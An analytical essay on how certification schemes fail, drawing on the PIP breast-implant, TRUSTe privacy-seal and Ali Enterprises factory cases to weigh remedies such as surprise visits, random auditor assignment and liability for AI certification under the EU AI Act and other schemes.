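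Gen Re, a reinsurance company, reports that the EU's older medical-device rules were criticized because makers paid the notified bodies, and a maker refused by one body could keep trying others until one approved its device.

The AI Act makes it harder for providers of face recognition systems to shop around for a lenient certifier. The provider has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses to approve a quality management system has to inform the others. But the provider still chooses where to apply and can try another body after a refusal. Voluntary certificates for hiring tools lack even these safeguards. One auditor in New York has no published failures. Its clients may have been unusually good, but those with poor results may also have kept them private.

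### PIP prepared for its inspections

The French company PIP sold nearly a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. It filled them with a cheap gel of its own instead of the approved silicone. There were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010, and PIP kept its certification throughout. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and according to the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, PIP switched production to the approved silicone before these checks and hid all evidence of the industrial silicone. A French government inspection uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

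More announced visits would probably have found nothing, since a factory with enough notice could pass 80 of them. If a factory visibly breaks the rules on one day in five, eight surprise visits have an 83% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.8^8).

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none at all in 2004. The auditors had access to the accounts that showed this. They had also recorded large and repeated departures from the approved procedures, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court found that the auditors' company, a French subcontractor of the notified body, had grown steadily closer to PIP.

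Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (*Schmitt*), the Court of Justice (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to stay alert and take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

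This is a reasonable compromise, but a notified body that looks at very little will find few warning signs, and so will seldom have to do more. The Cour de cassation reduced that problem by treating the gel purchases as a warning sign that should have led to a surprise visit.

The requirement was sound, because PIP's approval covered only the approved gel. But the evidence was poor, and TÜV had little incentive to look for better evidence because of its long commercial relationship with PIP.

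Third-party assessment under the AI Act could fail in a similar way. A company could submit one version of its face recognition model and sell another. To catch this, the notified body could compare digital fingerprints of the model it tested and the copy on a customer's server. It could also compare the company's bills for computing power with the training runs the company documented, much as TÜV could have compared gel with implants.

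### The websites that bought a privacy seal

Companies with weak reputations often have the most to gain from a certification mark. A well-known software company can rely on its name, while an unknown one may need a mark to get a meeting with a hospital. If the certifier checks very little, its mark will attract companies that couldn't win trust in other ways.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman judged the trustworthiness of about half a million popular sites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

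| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

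TRUSTe's members did worse than other sites on SiteAdvisor's tests even when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. This comparison matters because complex sites can fail the tests in more ways, which might have explained the result.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The study also warrants caution because Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses, and because SiteAdvisor measured some things that TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe didn't restrict what a site's downloads contained or how many emails the site sent. At one certified site, a single registration led to 485 emails a week.

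That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's reviewers, who could only apply the rules they had, but it does little to justify the seal. Few visitors would guess that a "trust" mark allowed 485 emails a week. They assumed the mark covered more than it did, as the personnel manager might with a certificate that covers only a complaints procedure.

TRUSTe also seldom acted against its members. Edelman cites a report of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its requirements were weak, it relied heavily on weak evidence from the sites themselves, and it had little incentive to be strict because it charged them up to $7,999 a year for the seal.

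A rival called BBBOnLine vetted applicants in more detail, and only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Still, if its members had been no better than other sites, there would have been about a 7% chance of a result this good. The stricter seal also stayed small, with BBBOnLine reporting 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

Voluntary AI certificates can attract weak companies more than others if the certifier lets a company choose an easy requirement. This won't happen with the CE marking because it will be compulsory for new hiring tools. But a manager can't use it to choose between tools if good and poor ones both carry it.

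### A factory certified three weeks before a fire

Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirms that the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, on 20 August 2012. The certificate was for SA8000, the organisation's standard for working conditions, including health and safety, child labour and wages. On 11 September the factory burned down, and more than 250 people died.

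According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, investigators found that the factory had no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. They also found that the owners had illegally added a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

RINA certified a Pakistani factory without ever visiting it. It had subcontracted the audit to a company called RI&CA, which did not have the scheme's accreditation. Social Accountability International, which wrote the standard, and the related organisation that accredited certifiers had not seen the building either. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* reports that two inspectors had visited it.

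Those inspectors may not have seen the factory on a normal day. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they didn't lie to auditors about their working conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who worked there for five years, said in testimony published by the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only for auditors' visits. RINA stood by its report and claimed in 2013 that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. Even if genuine, the photographs may not show whether the exits were usually locked.

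Repeated audits didn't help. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, said in a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety problems were left on its list. If managers prepare for every visit in the same way, further good reports add little evidence that a factory is safe.

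As with PIP, some records would have been harder to fake than the condition of the building. Police estimated that 1,293 people were inside when the fire started, but the factory had registered only 268 workers with the social security institution. An auditor who compared that register with the number of people at the sewing machines would have had good reason to doubt the managers' other claims.

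The standard's requirement for a safe workplace was adequate, but the evidence of compliance was unreliable, partly because the certifier had subcontracted the work. The scheme's accreditation body later banned subcontracting in Pakistan.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring notified bodies to make sure their subcontractors meet the same requirements, and by holding the notified bodies fully responsible for the subcontracted work. But a certificate for how employers use AI would still be vulnerable to staged visits. Antwerp's managers, for example, could lower their quota for the week of the audit. An auditor would do better to check a random week in the software's logs than to observe the week of the visit.

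### What people read into an AI label

Most research on AI labels tests whether they make people trust a system more, and the results are mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that certification labels increase people's trust in AI and therefore their willingness to adopt it. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, also concludes that labels can communicate trustworthiness. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists earlier studies, from 2008 and 2024, in which labels had no effect.

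The results may differ because a label's credibility depends on who issues it, and most people have never heard of any AI certifier. If so, a famous certifier's label would persuade more people than an obscure one's, even if the obscure certifier had done better tests.

The same review describes a "trust tipping point", an idea from research published in 2020. Labels can raise users' trust in a system below a certain level of trustworthiness, but not in one above it. If this applies to hiring tools, the company with the poor tool gains the most from a seal, and the same incentive seems to have harmed TRUSTe.

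The wording of a label can also affect how people see the technology. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios and fill in a questionnaire. The word "trustworthy" made no significant difference to their judgements of the scenarios, but it led them to expect the technology to be easier to use and to see it as more benevolent. Certifiers don't test for benevolence, so "reliable" seems the safer word for a label.

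A more detailed label isn't an easy solution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reports concerns that technical figures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Interviewees also had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves. One wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

More trust is only an improvement if the system deserves it. Pfeuffer (2026) points out that people's trust in an AI system need not match how trustworthy it is. A more useful study would show personnel managers the certificates of a good tool and a poor one, and test whether they could tell which was which. Researchers could also ask them what they thought the certifier had checked. I suspect that a plain sentence on the seal, such as "Compares shortlisting of men and women on 5,000 CVs; does not cover age", would prevent many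 wrong answers.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Accreditation is the usual safeguard, but it didn't prevent these failures. TÜV had official status as a notified body, and RINA worked within a scheme that accredited certifiers. An accreditation body that only reviews a certifier's files may miss what the certifier missed. It would learn more by repeating a few audits itself, without telling the certifier in advance which ones.

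The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays certifiers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants that had to hire environmental auditors. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

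The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to repeat measurements on a chimney than on a hiring tool, because engineers agree on how to measure smoke. Even so, the evidence from this experiment is much stronger than the evidence for most ideas about AI auditing.

The AI Act lets most providers choose their notified body, so random assignment would generally require a change in the law. The EU could try it first where the AI Office is responsible for outside assessments. The Commission already has to delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and if it also chose which one, it could use a lottery. With only a few notified bodies, however, a lottery wouldn't offer much variety.

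Requiring companies to change certifiers periodically limits how long the two have to get comfortable with each other. EU law normally makes banks, insurers and listed companies change their financial auditor after ten years. TÜV worked for PIP for about 13 years. But a new certifier needs time to understand the product, and if the company picks the replacement, it can pick a lenient one.

Unannounced visits deal directly with what PIP did. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires at least one every five years, so notified bodies will have to pay them to companies that sell stroke detectors. Annex VII of the AI Act, which applies to face recognition, provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention surprise ones. A surprise visit to a software company's office may not reveal much. A notified body would probably learn more from an unannounced test of a copy of the software that a customer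 is already using.

Access rights help only if the certifier uses them. The Court of Justice noted that TÜV already had the power to demand information, ask for tests and make unannounced visits. For AI systems, it would be better to require certifiers to carry out a few specific checks each year, such as comparing the model on sale with the one they certified.

Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a thorough audit costs €20,000 more than a quick one and lowers the chance of a €39 million damages bill by one in a thousand. The thorough audit saves the certifier an average of €39,000 in damages, which is more than its extra cost. If victims can't sue, or can't prove what the certifier missed, the certifier saves money by doing the quick audit.

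In February 2021, a French appeal court ordered TÜV to compensate women over PIP breast implants. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that more than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, or roughly €39 million in total. The Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV could be liable, and Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two similar rulings from 2024. TÜV's lawyer objected that PIP had committed the fraud but was absent from the case. PIP had gone into liquidation, which is when victims most need someone else to sue.

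The *Schmitt* ruling left certifiers' liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims based on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had hired TÜV to get its implants onto the market and the patients were not part of it. But the court allowed claims for breach of a law meant to protect patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The Court of Justice held that a similar rule for medical devices didn't by itself give patients a right to compensation. If a certified face recognition system wrongly keeps someone out of a stadium, whether they can get compensation from the notified body may therefore depend on which country's law applies.

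Liability has been less effective in the Ali Enterprises case. In September 2018, survivors' groups filed a complaint about RINA with the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for companies. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, months of mediation produced an agreement to pay the families and improve RINA's audits, but RINA refused to sign it.

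Nobody has shown that the PIP judgments made certifiers more careful. Certifiers might instead charge more or refuse unusual products. Edelman suggests making them liable only for their worst mistakes, those that fall short of a reasonable standard of care. A cheaper proposal in the same paper is to publish complaints about certified companies, which would have drawn attention to the 3,416 complaints that led to nothing.

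### Assurance schemes outside the EU

Countries outside the EU rely more on voluntary schemes, so companies need a reason to take part.

| Scheme | Who assesses | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: assurance roadmap, 2025 | Private assurance firms | Evidence to show customers |
| South Korea: certification under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Outside certifiers | Priority when public bodies buy high-impact AI |
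| Singapore: AI Verify, launched in 2022 | Usually the company itself | A report to show customers |
| California: SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 | Private bodies that the state designates | Some protection in lawsuits |

The British plan is mainly about building an industry. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department expected that contribution to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market.

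The roadmap's first steps were to be a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and a description of the skills they need. Starting there is sensible, because a seal is worth little if nobody knows what an AI auditor should be able to do. But assessors could ignore the code, and it wouldn't change who pays them. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the new government may have other plans.

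Under South Korea's law, companies should try to get high-impact AI certified before they offer it, but certification is not mandatory. The preference for certified products in public purchasing could be a strong incentive for a company that sells to hospitals. It also makes a certificate that is easy to get more valuable, so public buyers should ask what the certifier tested.

Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with questions about a company's procedures. It doesn't set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased, so an honest company can't claim to have "passed". That avoids one of TRUSTe's problems, but when a company tests itself, a buyer still has to trust the company's choice of data.

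The California bill proposed private verification bodies that would certify AI developers and models. Supporters argue that specialist bodies can update their requirements faster than legislators can. But a developer would choose the body whose certification gave it legal protection. If a victim then couldn't win damages from the developer, the body's own liability would matter even more.

Developers of the most advanced models also control much of outside evaluators' access to them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how far they involve third parties in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer, even if the developer isn't paying it. A legal right to test the models would reduce that pressure.

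*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluation organisation METR, which holds that capability tests before release are no longer enough by themselves to keep developers accountable. Evaluators would also need access to records of how the models behave in use.

### Should a certificate require evidence of benefit?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and a safety benchmark from Stanford. They rated each as strong, partial or none on qualities such as measurement, independent assurance and usefulness to buyers. The instruments did well on structures, procedures and risk management, but none required evidence that a system benefits the communities it is supposed to serve.

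Six of the ten instruments gave buyers no recognisable signal, and only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, scored "strong" on this criterion. The people affected by AI had little say in most of the instruments. The scores are the researchers' own judgements from published documents, but the main finding is convincing, since ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers a company's procedures rather than any particular tool.

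One proposal is for independent certification with several levels, comparable to the four levels of LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A company could reach the lowest level with evidence that many developers already collect, but would need increasingly good evidence of real benefits to reach the higher ones. For a CV tool that hospitals use to hire nurses, a high level might require evidence that the hospitals hired better nurses, or that good applicants with unusual careers got more interviews.

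The personnel manager would learn far more from such evidence than from a certificate for procedures, but it would be expensive to collect. People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. The hospital may want to fill posts faster, while applicants may want an explanation when it rejects them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define the benefits. That is right in principle, but it leaves open who speaks for people who have applied for a job once.

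The Digital Trust Council promotes certification, so its proposal predictably presents certification as the answer. But the council takes the risk of capture seriously. It calls for certifiers with no conflicts of interest with the AI industry, public-interest governance, openness about methods, independent oversight, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

An oversight body could start by sending the same hiring tool to five certifiers, without telling them it was a test, and publishing all five results. If three passed the tool and two failed it, buyers would learn that the result can depend on the certifier, which they couldn't learn from a seal.
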